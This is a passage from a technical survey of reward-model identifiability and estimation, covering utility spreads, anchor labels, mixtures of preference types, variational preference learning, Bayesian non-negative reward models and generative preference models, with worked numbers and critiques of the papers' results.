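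When the response noise has a fixed scale, multiplying all the utilities by a constant changes the choice probabilities, but adding a constant to them still does not. For example, if the utilities grow tenfold while the noise stays the same, choices become more predictable. The Bradley-Terry model has fixed noise and no spreads, so only the zero point of its utilities is arbitrary.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves both results for normal reward models with one constant and one factor for the whole data set. The same argument lets each prompt have its own constant and factor, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Only the network's tendency to treat similar prompts alike ties the prompts' scales together. This matters for Sun and colleagues' overlap penalty, which compares an answer's density with stored densities for answers to other prompts.

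### Does fixed noise determine the spread?

Normal noise with a fixed standard deviation does not determine the scale of the utilities. If each error has standard deviation $s$, an item's spread $\sigma$ affects the preference probability only through the sum $\sigma^2 + s^2$. We can multiply all the means by $k > 1$ and replace each variance $\sigma^2$ with $k^2\sigma^2 + (k^2-1)s^2$. Every sum then grows by a factor of $k^2$, and every preference probability stays the same.

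For logistic noise, we can derive an approximate version of this result. The curve $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,x)$ is close to the logistic curve, so the difference between the two errors behaves roughly like a normal variable with variance $8/\pi$. Writing $v$ for the variance of an item's utility,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{8/\pi + v_A + v_B}}\right).$$

Now multiply all means by $k$ and replace each $v$ with $k^2v + (k^2-1)\,4/\pi$. The quantity under the root becomes

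$$\frac{8}{\pi} + k^2(v_A+v_B) + (k^2-1)\frac{8}{\pi} = k^2\left(\frac{8}{\pi}+v_A+v_B\right),$$

and $k$ cancels.

For example, suppose A's utility exceeds B's by exactly 1, with no spread. Taking $k = 2$ gives a second model with a mean difference of 2 and a variance of 3.82 for each item. Under the approximation, both models give the same probability that A is preferred. With exact logistic noise, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.729, which differ only because the logistic and normal curves are slightly different. For a single pair, we can make them equal by changing the mean difference from 2 to 2.016.

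Telling the two models apart therefore requires at least three items. The table compares a model of three equally spaced items without spreads to the closest model in which every utility has a variance of 3.82.

| | No spreads | Variance of 3.82 each |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring means | 1 | 1.97 |
| Probability that an item beats the one just below it | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| Probability that the top item beats the bottom one | 0.881 | 0.885 |
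| Overlap of neighbouring densities (Bhattacharyya coefficient) | 0 | 0.88 |

If the model without spreads is true, we need about 60,000 comparisons of these three items for an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model with spreads at the 5 per cent level. That calculation also assumes that people's response noise is exactly logistic, which nobody has good reason to believe. Suppose instead that the noise were normal and everybody agreed about every item, so the true utilities had no spread. A model with logistic noise would then fit better as its spreads grew, because adding a wide normal spread to logistic noise makes the total nearly normal. With enough items and comparisons, the fitted spreads would increase without limit.

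Comparisons among several items can still show which have wider densities, because the transformation preserves the order of their variances. It doesn't preserve the ratios between them. With $k = 2$, variances of 1 and 4 become 7.8 and 19.8.

### Spreads learned from one label per pair

Sun and colleagues argue that PURM's uncertainty estimates are sound even though it learns them only from ordinary comparisons. The near-invariance makes this claim hard to accept, at least for the size of the spreads.

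When a prompt has only two answers, labels for that pair can give only one probability, however many we collect. A probability near one half could mean that the two means are close or that the densities are wide, and it doesn't tell us which answer has the wider density. Pairs usually have a single label, so we don't know even this probability. Any further information about the spreads has to come from other pairs, through similarities the network finds between answers.

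Other influences on training can easily outweigh this information. In the three-item example, the true model fits better by only 0.00006 nats per comparison. With 1,000 independent draws per comparison, the logarithm bias lowers the log-likelihood of the model with spreads by about 0.00023 nats, nearly four times as much. Accurate quadrature would remove that bias, but the starting values and length of training could still affect which of the almost equally well-fitting models the network learns.

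This choice affects the rewards, because PURM's penalty depends on the overlap, which is 0 for one model in the table and 0.88 for the other. Scoring answers by a low quantile also depends on the choice. Suppose answer X has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while answer Y has a mean of 0 and no spread. Their 1 per cent quantiles are −0.3 and 0, so a cautious developer would choose Y. After the transformation with $k = 2$, the quantiles are −2.5 and −4.5, so the developer would choose X, although the probability that X beats Y barely changes, from 0.845 to 0.851.

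A learned spread may still help flag disagreement, as it did in *Diverging Preferences*, but that is no evidence that a spread of 2 means twice as much uncertainty as a spread of 1.

### Two thresholds per answer

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* supplements comparisons with two yes-or-no labels on each individual answer. These labels, called anchors, record whether the answer's utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Together they grade the answer as bad, normal or good.

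The proof that these labels identify the mean $r$ and the standard deviation $s$ takes a few lines. If the utility is normal, it exceeds threshold $\tau_k$ with probability

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

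Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and A's utility exceeds them with probabilities 0.76 and 0.24. Then $z_1 = 0.707$ and $z_2 = -0.707$, so $s = 2/1.414 = 1.414$ and $r = 1$, as in the running example.

The thresholds fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale. Because the same thresholds apply to every prompt, they also make spreads comparable across prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do. If the thresholds are too close together, the two labels are nearly redundant, and if they are too extreme, almost every answer gets the same labels.

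The proof never uses the comparisons, because the threshold probabilities already determine both numbers. With finite data, the comparisons make the estimates more precise. But estimating the threshold probabilities for a group requires many of its members to grade answers and to mean the same thing by "good". *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why this is difficult. One user rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10, and another rates them 7, 8 and 9. Both rank the films in the same order, so their comparisons would agree even though their grades differ. A spread estimated from thresholds would include such differences in strictness.

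The anchor paper first tests the method on simulated data, where the true means and spreads are known and each answer's labels depend on a utility drawn from its true density. On average over 20 random seeds, the anchored model recovered both means and spreads better than a normal model trained only on comparisons. It was still clearly better when 40 per cent of the anchor labels were corrupted.

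### Anchors supplied by other models

The real data sets have no such grades, so the paper obtains them from three other models. One is a 3-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The other two are the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rate each answer on six qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores.

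The comparisons come from four data sets with several opinions per pair. In PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are ten reward models. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench for a 1-billion-parameter network. The models in columns 2 and 4 to 7 train on soft labels.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Normal, no anchors | Skywork anchors | V4-Pro anchors | V4-Flash anchors |
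|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

Anchors usually helped, but by very different amounts. The 19-point gain over the normal model on MultiPref is less impressive than it looks, because that model scored below chance. With a 3-billion-parameter network, Skywork anchors raised accuracy on MultiPref from 73.2 to 82.1 per cent, and V4-Flash anchors raised it on HelpSteer3 from 78.7 to 83.8. With an 8-billion-parameter network on HelpSteer2, the normal model already reached 88.2 per cent, and the anchored versions scored between 87.6 and 88.8.

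On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the gains were smaller. The 3-billion-parameter network trained on HelpSteer3 reached 63.0 per cent with Skywork anchors and 60.9 with plain Bradley-Terry. When the training data was MultiPref, Bradley-Terry scored higher, with 59.3 per cent compared with 58.2 for the version with V4-Flash anchors.

These experiments do not show that identifying the spread caused the gains, because none of the baselines received the anchor labels. Those labels carry information about quality from models that are often much better judges than the networks in training. The Skywork model alone scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, V4-Pro 86.1 and V4-Flash 81.7. Skywork's developers curated 26 million comparisons, while the MultiPref training set has about 8,000. The obvious control is a Bradley-Terry network trained on the same labels, with fixed noise and no learned spread. If it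 improved as much, the extra supervision would explain the gains.

Some networks with V4-Flash anchors outscored V4-Flash itself, so copying the labelling model does not fully explain the results either. Combining human comparisons with a model's grades may produce a better judge than the grades alone.

The spreads are harder to justify than the accuracy. The proof requires threshold probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which arise when an answer's utility varies between people or occasions. In the real data, each answer has one score from one model, and the labels record whether that score is above the threshold. Each answer's label is therefore fixed, so $q_k$ is 0 or 1 and $\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ is infinite. The anchor loss is lowest when the network puts each answer's mean on the correct side of the thresholds and shrinks the answer's spread to zero. A spread remains only where the network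 cannot predict the grade or where the human comparisons counteract this shrinkage, so it mixes the network's errors with human disagreement.

The paper reports a practical benefit. Its anchored model selected better answers from a set of several when it scored them by a low quantile than by a higher one. Policies trained against anchored models also stayed stable during reinforcement learning, unlike the one trained against the normal model. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13B, judged the answers in both tests, so human judges have yet to confirm either result. Cheap grades from a strong model look worthwhile for a developer who wants a more accurate reward model, but measuring disagreement between people would require grades from people.

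### Only the order survives without noise

If each item has a fixed utility and people always choose the item with the higher one, comparisons determine only the order of the items. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same choices as 0, 1 and 100. Any increasing transformation of the utilities fits equally well because it preserves their order.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, prove this for rankings, which they treat as the limit of a model whose Gumbel noise shrinks to zero. Noise makes distances measurable because an item that wins 95 per cent of the time must be further ahead than one that wins 60 per cent of the time. Mikkola and colleagues note that the distances are still known only relative to the scale of the noise.

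The noiseless case matters in practice when a language model supplies the labels. If the language model never contradicts its own ranking, its labels contain no information about the distances between utilities. The sizes of the gaps between a reward model's scores then come entirely from how the reward model was trained.

### Types of people

A *mixture* model divides people into a few types, each with its own Bradley-Terry utilities. Suppose half of a population has utilities $u$ and the other half has exactly the opposite utilities, $-u$. For a pair whose utilities differ by $d$, the preference probability is

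$$\tfrac12\sigma(d) + \tfrac12\sigma(-d) = \tfrac12.$$

This holds for every pair and every $u$. One comparison per person therefore cannot distinguish a completely polarised population from one that is indifferent to everything.

Suppose some people rank their top $l_1$ items and others rank a set of $l_2$ items. Zhao and Xia (2019) show in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that a mixture of $k$ types is then not identifiable if $l_1 + l_2 \le 2k - 1$. For two types the limit is 3, so comparisons of pairs ($l_2 = 2$) are not enough even if other people name their overall favourite ($l_1 = 1$). Zhao and Xia also prove that several richer kinds of data are enough for two types, including rankings of four items, everybody's top three, or everybody's top two together with pairs.

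Zhang and colleagues prove, however, that two Bradley-Terry types are *generically* identifiable from pairs alone if there are at least five items. The exceptions, such as the polarised population, form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. This is compatible with Zhao and Xia's theorem, which addresses whether any exceptions exist, not how rare they are.

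Counting equations and unknowns makes the requirement of five items plausible. For $n$ items, each of the two types has $n - 1$ free utilities, and the share of people in each type adds one more unknown, for a total of $2n - 1$. The data supply $n(n-1)/2$ preference probabilities, each of which gives one equation. Four items therefore give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five items give 10 equations for 9. Because the equations are polynomial, having enough of them does not guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore use algebraic geometry to show that if the solution is unique at one suitable set of parameters, it is unique at almost all sets. They then check one such set by computer.

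Generic identifiability assumes that the preference probabilities are known exactly, so it does not guarantee that the two types can be recovered from a finite data set. Suppose the polarised population is split 51 to 49 instead of evenly. For a pair with $d = 2$, the preference probability is then 0.508, and it takes about 17,000 comparisons of that pair just to put the expected win rate two standard errors above one half, let alone to recover the two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) accordingly warns against interpreting the fitted parameters of such mixtures too readily.

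Repeated choices by the same person also help here. In the evenly polarised population, a person who compares the pair with $d = 2$ twice gives the same answer both times with probability 0.79, compared with 0.5 for someone who is indifferent. Many earlier methods for fitting mixtures assume that the modeller knows which comparisons come from the same person or type, and Zhang and colleagues point out that comparisons grouped this way are much more informative than separate ones.

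No fixed number of repeated comparisons per person is always enough to rank two items by average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs, for any number $d$ of repetitions, two populations that answer with identical frequencies but have opposite rankings. If a person chooses A over B with probability $p$, then $d$ repeated answers determine only the population averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^d$. The person's utility difference is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is not a polynomial in $p$, so those averages do not determine its mean.

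Asking each person to compare A and B twice may not reveal which has the higher average utility. Suppose that in one population, 20 per cent of people choose A with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4. In a second population, 20 per cent choose A with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.6. In both populations, 29 per cent of people pick A twice, 29 per cent pick B twice and 42 per cent switch. But A's average utility is 0.115 higher than B's in the first population and 0.115 lower in the second. Asking a third time distinguishes the populations, since 19.7 per cent of the first would pick A all three times, compared with 17.3 per cent of the second.

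## When many comparisons share one unknown

An annotator's tastes influence all of their choices. The choices may be independent once we know the tastes, but until then each choice helps predict the next. To find the probability of several choices by one person, we must therefore multiply the choice probabilities for each possible set of tastes before averaging over the tastes.

In the evenly polarised population from earlier, half the annotators put A ahead of B by 2 and half put B ahead by 2. Annotators in the first half pick A with probability 0.881 and those in the second half with probability 0.119. The average is 0.5, so multiplying averages gives a probability of 0.25 that one annotator picks A twice in independent repeats. The correct value is the average of 0.881² and 0.119², which is 0.395. For ten picks in a row, the correct value is 0.14 and the product of averages is 0.001.

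The wrong formula treats each choice as if a different person had made it, and so discards the evidence of disagreement. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows how much that evidence can help, using a simple game in which a system must predict which of two answers a random user will prefer. The system is right half the time if it knows only the population average, and 88 per cent of the time if it knows each user's own choice probability. Learning those probabilities requires only an anonymous rater ID on each comparison.

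### The likelihood for repeated choices

In a mixed logit model, person $n$ has tastes $\beta$ drawn from a density $f(\beta \mid \theta)$, and the modeller wants to estimate $\theta$. Let $d_{nt}(\beta)$ be the utility difference in the person's comparison $t$, and let $s_{nt}$ be 1 if they chose the first item and −1 if they chose the second. The probability of all $T$ choices is

$$L_n(\theta) = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \sigma\big(s_{nt}\, d_{nt}(\beta)\big)\Big]\, f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta,$$

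and the log-likelihood is the sum of $\log L_n$ over people. To simulate it, draw a set of tastes, multiply the probabilities of all the person's choices under that draw, and average the products over many draws. With hundreds of choices the products become too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so programs add logarithms and subtract the largest total before exponentiating.

The estimate gets noisier as $T$ grows. In the running example, the utility difference between A and B varies across people with mean 1 and variance 4. Suppose one person compares A and B repeatedly.

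| Comparisons | Times A chosen | Variance of one draw's product, divided by the squared mean | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.15 | 115 |
| 100 | 70 | 5.5 | 550 |

After 100 choices, only utility differences near 0.85 fit the data well, so most draws contribute almost nothing. The useful range shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the number of draws needed grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A fine enough grid would still work for this single taste, but with $K$ tastes the number of draws needed grows roughly as $T^{K/2}$. If a person has five independent tastes and each affects ten comparisons like those in the table, drawing all five together takes about 4,500 draws for the same accuracy. With 100 comparisons per taste, it takes over a million. The downward bias of the logarithm grows in proportion to the same relative variance.

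### Importance sampling and variational inference

For repeated choices, importance sampling can draw $\beta$ from a density $q$ that takes the person's choices into account, and weight each draw by $f(\beta)/q(\beta)$. The ideal $q$ is the posterior, the distribution of tastes given the choices, because every weighted draw would then give exactly $L_n$. Computing the posterior requires $L_n$, so a common substitute is a density centred on the posterior's peak, with a width based on the curvature there.

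For the person who chose A seven times out of ten, the peak is at 0.86 and the width is 0.65. A Student's t distribution with that centre and scale and five degrees of freedom reduces the relative variance from 1.15 to 0.04, so four draws give the same precision as 115 did before. A normal density with the same centre and width is unsuitable because its tails are thinner than the posterior's. A rare draw can then receive an enormous weight, and the variance here is infinite. The program also has to find a new peak for each person whenever $\theta$ changes, which takes a lot of computation when there are many annotators.

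Variational inference avoids the average of products. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\log L_n \;\ge\; E_{\beta\sim q}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big(s_{nt}\,d_{nt}(\beta)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f).$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $f$ and grows as the two become more different. Training maximises the right-hand side over both $\theta$ and $q$. The choices now enter as a sum, so one draw from $q$ gives an unbiased estimate of the bound's gradient.

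The bound falls below $\log L_n$ by the divergence of $q$ from the posterior. In the half-and-half population, an annotator who picks A twice has a log-likelihood of −0.93 and a 0.98 probability of belonging to the group that favours A. If $q$ assigns that group a probability of 0.98, the bound equals the log-likelihood. The bound drops to −1.02 if $q$ assigns 0.9, and to −2.25 if $q$ ignores the choices and stays at 0.5. This last case is the one-draw training objective that makes spreads collapse, so the bound is useful only if $q$ responds to the choices.

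### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, apply this bound to reward models. They summarise each annotator's tastes in a vector $z$ and train a network, the encoder, to produce $q$ directly from the annotator's choices. This replaces the separate search for each person. One training step works as follows:

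1. Pick an annotator, a few of their comparisons as context, and another of their comparisons to predict.
2. Use a pretrained language model to turn each prompt and answer into a vector.
3. Feed the context to the encoder, which combines the two vectors and the label of each comparison and then merges the comparisons through an attention layer. Its output is the mean and variance of a normal density over $z$.
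4. Draw $z$ from that density and pass it to the reward network together with each new answer, giving a score $r(y, z)$.
5. Minimise $-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+,z)-r(y^-,z)\big)$ plus a multiple of the divergence between the encoder's density and a standard normal one.

On larger data sets, the encoder learned well only when training repeated each comparison with four or eight different contexts. The encoder estimates a new user's $z$ from their answers to two to eight questions, without retraining.

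The scale of the learned rewards varied widely with $z$, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced an item's reward with a number between 0 and 1, its average probability of beating other items for that user. The change improved the policies in simulated control tasks. In one task, annotators wanted a robot to reach different goals in a maze. The Bradley-Terry model averaged their rewards and led the robot to the wrong place, while the personalised policy did about as well as one given the goal. Choosing the questions expected to give the most information about $z$ halved the number of questions needed.

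The language-model experiments use artificial users. In the Pets data, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but not on the order of the middle two. In the UltraFeedback data, each user always prefers the answer with the higher score on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Data and base model | Bradley-Terry | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
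|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only, GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two users, Llama 2 7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four users, GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The baselines score near 50 in the two-user rows because the data exclude pairs on which all users agreed. When two equally common users always disagree, no single score per answer can be right more than half the time. The 25-point gain therefore shows that the encoder can use a few labels to tell two rules apart, which is much easier than learning the tastes of real people. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large, realistic data set of diverse opinions. Their method tolerates careless answers. It still beat the baselines when they flipped a quarter of the context labels at test time, and it matched Bradley-Terry when they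 flipped half, which leaves the labels with no information about the user.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often fails on harder data. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the encoder produces the same density for everyone and the reward network learns to ignore $z$. One sign is that replacing the encoder's $z$ with random noise barely changes the predictions. They tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three weights on the divergence and three random seeds. With four artificial users, the encoder collapsed at every weight, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.0 per cent, almost the same as Bradley-Terry's 57.1. With two users, the encoder collapsed only at the smallest weight, but even without collapse the model scored 62.4 per cent against Bradley-Terry's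 62.3.

The weight on the divergence is a plausible cause of the collapse. For an annotator with $N$ comparisons, the bound subtracts the divergence once from a sum of $N$ terms, so each comparison's share is $1/N$ of it. Poddar and colleagues write the bound for a single comparison, and so subtract the whole divergence from each one. At full weight, that objective can never exceed the log-probability of the choice for an annotator we know nothing about, so identifying the annotator brings no gain. But Kim and Kim used weights between 3 in 10 million and 3 in 100,000, which would suit annotators with more than 30,000 comparisons each. Too strong a penalty can hardly explain a collapse at the smallest of these weights. Kim and Kim suggest instead that noisy labels make the encoder unstable and that the reward network can fit the labels well enough without the encoder. With weights this small,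 the width of the encoder's density also no longer measures how uncertain we should be about the annotator.

Their remedy is to create an opposite annotator for each real one by reversing every choice, then train the encoder to flip the sign of its mean for the opposite annotator while keeping the variance unchanged. They also use a more flexible density for $z$ and let the reward network adjust how strongly it depends on $z$. The 3-billion-parameter model then scored 61.6 per cent with four users and 63.3 with two, without collapsing. These results come from the developers of a rival method, who may have tuned the original less carefully. The two papers' scores also aren't comparable, since plain Bradley-Terry gets about 62 per cent on the two-user data in one and 50 in the other.

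### Uncertain network weights

Every comparison in the data set depends on the same unknown reward model weights. Suppose extra length is equally likely to add 2 to an answer's utility or subtract 2. If the answers in each of two pairs differ only in length, the probability that the longer one wins both times is again 0.395, because length has the same effect in both pairs.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, apply the idea to the last layer of the network only. In their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), each answer has a vector $\theta$ of 1,024 non-negative factors, and all answers share a vector $\Phi$ of 1,024 non-negative weights. The score is $\theta^\top\Phi$. They write the preference probability for one pair as an integral over $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\Phi$. For a whole data set, the product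 over pairs has to go inside the integral over $\Phi$:

$$\int p(\Phi) \prod_n \left[\iint \sigma\big(\theta_{n1}^\top\Phi-\theta_{n2}^\top\Phi\big)\,p(\theta_{n1})\,p(\theta_{n2})\,d\theta_{n1}\,d\theta_{n2}\right] d\Phi.$$

With 40,000 pairs of different answers, that is an integral over about 82 million numbers.

Each factor and weight has a gamma prior, set in the algorithm to an exponential density with mean 1, which favours values near zero. The approximation gives each an independent Weibull density, a flexible distribution over positive numbers. A draw is $\lambda(-\log(1-u))^{1/k}$ with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, so gradients can be computed with respect to the scale $\lambda$ and the shape $k$. The language model predicts these parameters for each answer's factors. Each training step draws every factor and weight once and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus $10^{-5}$ times the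 divergences from the priors. The derivation and the printed algorithm give the divergence in opposite directions, and only the derivation's version yields a lower bound.

The small multiplier is about right for $\Phi$, because the bound spreads $\Phi$'s divergence over all 40,000 comparisons. It is far too small for the factors, because each answer has its own factors and the bound counts their divergence in full. The density for an answer's factors also depends only on the answer, not on which answer won, so training with one draw makes it collapse toward a point, and such a weak penalty does little to prevent this. The model probably learns much less uncertainty about each answer than its integral suggests.

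The rankings improved. The table gives percentage accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on held-out data from Unified-Feedback, its training source, and on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Held-out, 40,000 pairs | RewardBench, 40,000 pairs | Held-out, 400,000 pairs | RewardBench, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 64.5 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| Bradley-Terry ensemble | 69.9 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
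| InfoRM | 71.6 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 72.7 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

InfoRM, which limits how much information the network keeps about each answer, comes close to BNRM's results and beat it on RewardBench by 80.7 to 79.5 with a newer Gemma model and the larger training set. For an already strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, BNRM raised the score only from 93.1 to 93.6, but it added 1.3 per cent to the training time of a model that size. On a test where the worse answers are deliberately longer, BNRM cut the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12. BNRM both makes the factors non-negative and mostly inactive and averages over uncertain weights, so the improvement may come more from the first change than the second.

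The reinforcement learning results are weaker than they look. Duan and colleagues report that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against BNRM raised its average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points, but their scores for those benchmarks give a gain of 7.5. Nearly all of that gain comes from two reading and trivia tests, and scores on the other six improved by 0.6 points on average. For a second policy, they report a gain of 6.6 points, but their scores give 0.2. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained Llama policy 51 per cent of the time and the untrained one 31 per cent. This suggests the training helped, but an ordinary reward model might have helped as much.

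### Written reasoning as the unknown

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they score an answer. The data record which answer a person preferred but contain no such reasoning, so the likelihood has to average over everything the model might have written. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, train a model of this kind. It reads one answer $y$, writes an assessment $o$, and is then asked whether the answer is good. The score is the probability of "Yes", written $\pi(a \mid y, o)$. Averaging over assessments gives

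$$p^{\pm} = E_{o}\big[\pi(a \mid y^{\pm}, o)\big], \qquad P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with $p^+$ and $p^-$ as the worths. The averages come before the ratio, and the order matters. Suppose half the assessments of A lead to a "Yes" probability of 0.9 and half to 0.1, while B always gets 0.5. The ratio of averages is 0.5, but averaging the ratios would give 0.40.

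A variational bound does not carry over directly to this ratio. The log-likelihood is $\log p^+ - \log(p^+ + p^-)$, and a lower bound on each logarithm leaves the difference unbounded from below, because the second one is subtracted. Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient instead. Differentiating the negative log-likelihood gives

$$\nabla \ell = -\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\,\big(\nabla\log p^+ - \nabla\log p^-\big).$$

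The fraction is the model's probability of the wrong outcome, the same factor $1-P$ that appears in the ordinary reward-model gradient. For the remaining terms, they use the score-function form with $n$ sampled assessments:

$$\nabla\log p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid y,o_i)+\nabla\log\pi(o_i\mid y)\big], \qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a\mid y,o_i)}{\sum_j \pi(a\mid y,o_j)}.$$

The first term inside the brackets changes how the model scores an answer given its assessment, and the second changes which assessments it writes.

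Suppose four assessments of the preferred answer give "Yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and four of the rejected answer give 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The pair's weight is the estimated probability of the wrong outcome, 0.8/2.8, or 0.29. The preferred answer's assessments get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so training reinforces the most favourable one most strongly. If the person had chosen the other answer, the pair would be mispredicted and its weight would be 0.71, two and a half times as much. The paper's printed formula for the estimated weight has the preferred answer's sum in the numerator, which contradicts the derivation and would reverse this effect.

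Like other ratio estimates, this one is biased with a fixed number of draws. Feng and colleagues used four draws per answer, each up to 1,000 tokens long. They also applied the update for the assessments through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that standardises rewards within each group of samples. A group of nearly equal weights then has as much influence as a group of very different ones, so the training does not follow the derived gradient exactly.

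The experiments covered helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics, with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs each. This table gives percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| GRAM, both answers together, no reasoning | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| GRPO, reasoning about both answers together | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
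| GRPO, reasoning about each answer separately | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

Across four base models, the gain over Bradley-Terry was 1.3 to 4.8 points on the first task, 1.4 to 2.7 on the second, and 3.1 to 9.1 on the third. The test sets have only 784 to 1,000 pairs, so a gain of one or two points could be chance in any one comparison, but there was a gain in all twelve. For one of the models, the figures in two of the paper's tables differ by up to 2.2 points. The GRPO baselines had no supervised training in the required output format, which may explain part of their poor results. However, a published reasoning model with such training reached only 62.7, 52.2 and 55.0 per cent.

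Removing the weight for mispredicted pairs from the training objective lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 70.5 to 59.1 on the first task and from 81.6 to 62.1 on mathematics. Without the weight, the objective is just $\log p^+ - \log p^-$, which training can keep increasing by widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Giving an ordinary Bradley-Terry model assessments written in advance by the untrained model changed its accuracy by less than a point on every task, so the benefit seems to come from learning which assessments to write.

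### The three integrals side by side

More draws would reduce the main error only for written reasoning. In the other two methods, the main errors come from the approximating density and the weight on its divergence.

| | Variational preference learning | Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model | Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | One annotator's tastes, across that person's comparisons | The last layer's weights, across the whole data set | One assessment covers an answer's whole score, but different pairs share nothing |
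| Dimension of the integral | The length of $z$ for each annotator | 1,024 for the weights, plus 1,024 for each answer | A sum over texts of up to 1,000 tokens for each answer |
| Approximation | A normal density from an encoder, trained on a lower bound | Independent Weibull densities, trained on a lower bound with one draw per step | Four sampled texts per answer, weighted by their "Yes" probabilities |
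| Main error | The encoder may ignore the annotator | Densities that are probably too narrow | Noise and ratio bias from having only four texts |

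## Learning a density over items from comparisons

A utility density describes uncertainty or disagreement about one item's utility. We can also learn a density over the items themselves from comparisons. Suppose a housing expert believes that some combinations of income, house age and number of rooms are common in a district and others are rare. That belief is a density $p(x)$ over combinations $x$. When we ask which of two combinations is more likely, the expert compares $p(x)$ with $p(x')$, and the model uses $\log p(x)$ as the utility of $x$.

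Each item then has one fixed utility, and the preference probability is the link function evaluated at $\log p(x) - \log p(x')$, so there is no integral to estimate. With logistic noise of scale 1, this probability equals $p(x)/(p(x)+p(x'))$, so the density is the Bradley-Terry worth. If $p(x) = 4p(x')$, the expert picks $x$ with probability 0.8. Learning $p$ is hard because it must integrate to 1 over all items, including the many that nobody has compared.

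### Reward models as densities

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, apply this reading to reward models. They assume that an annotator has an implicit density $p^*$ over answers and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula. If every pair of answers can come up for comparison, the expected reward-model loss is lowest when

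$$e^{r(x)} \propto p^*(x).$$

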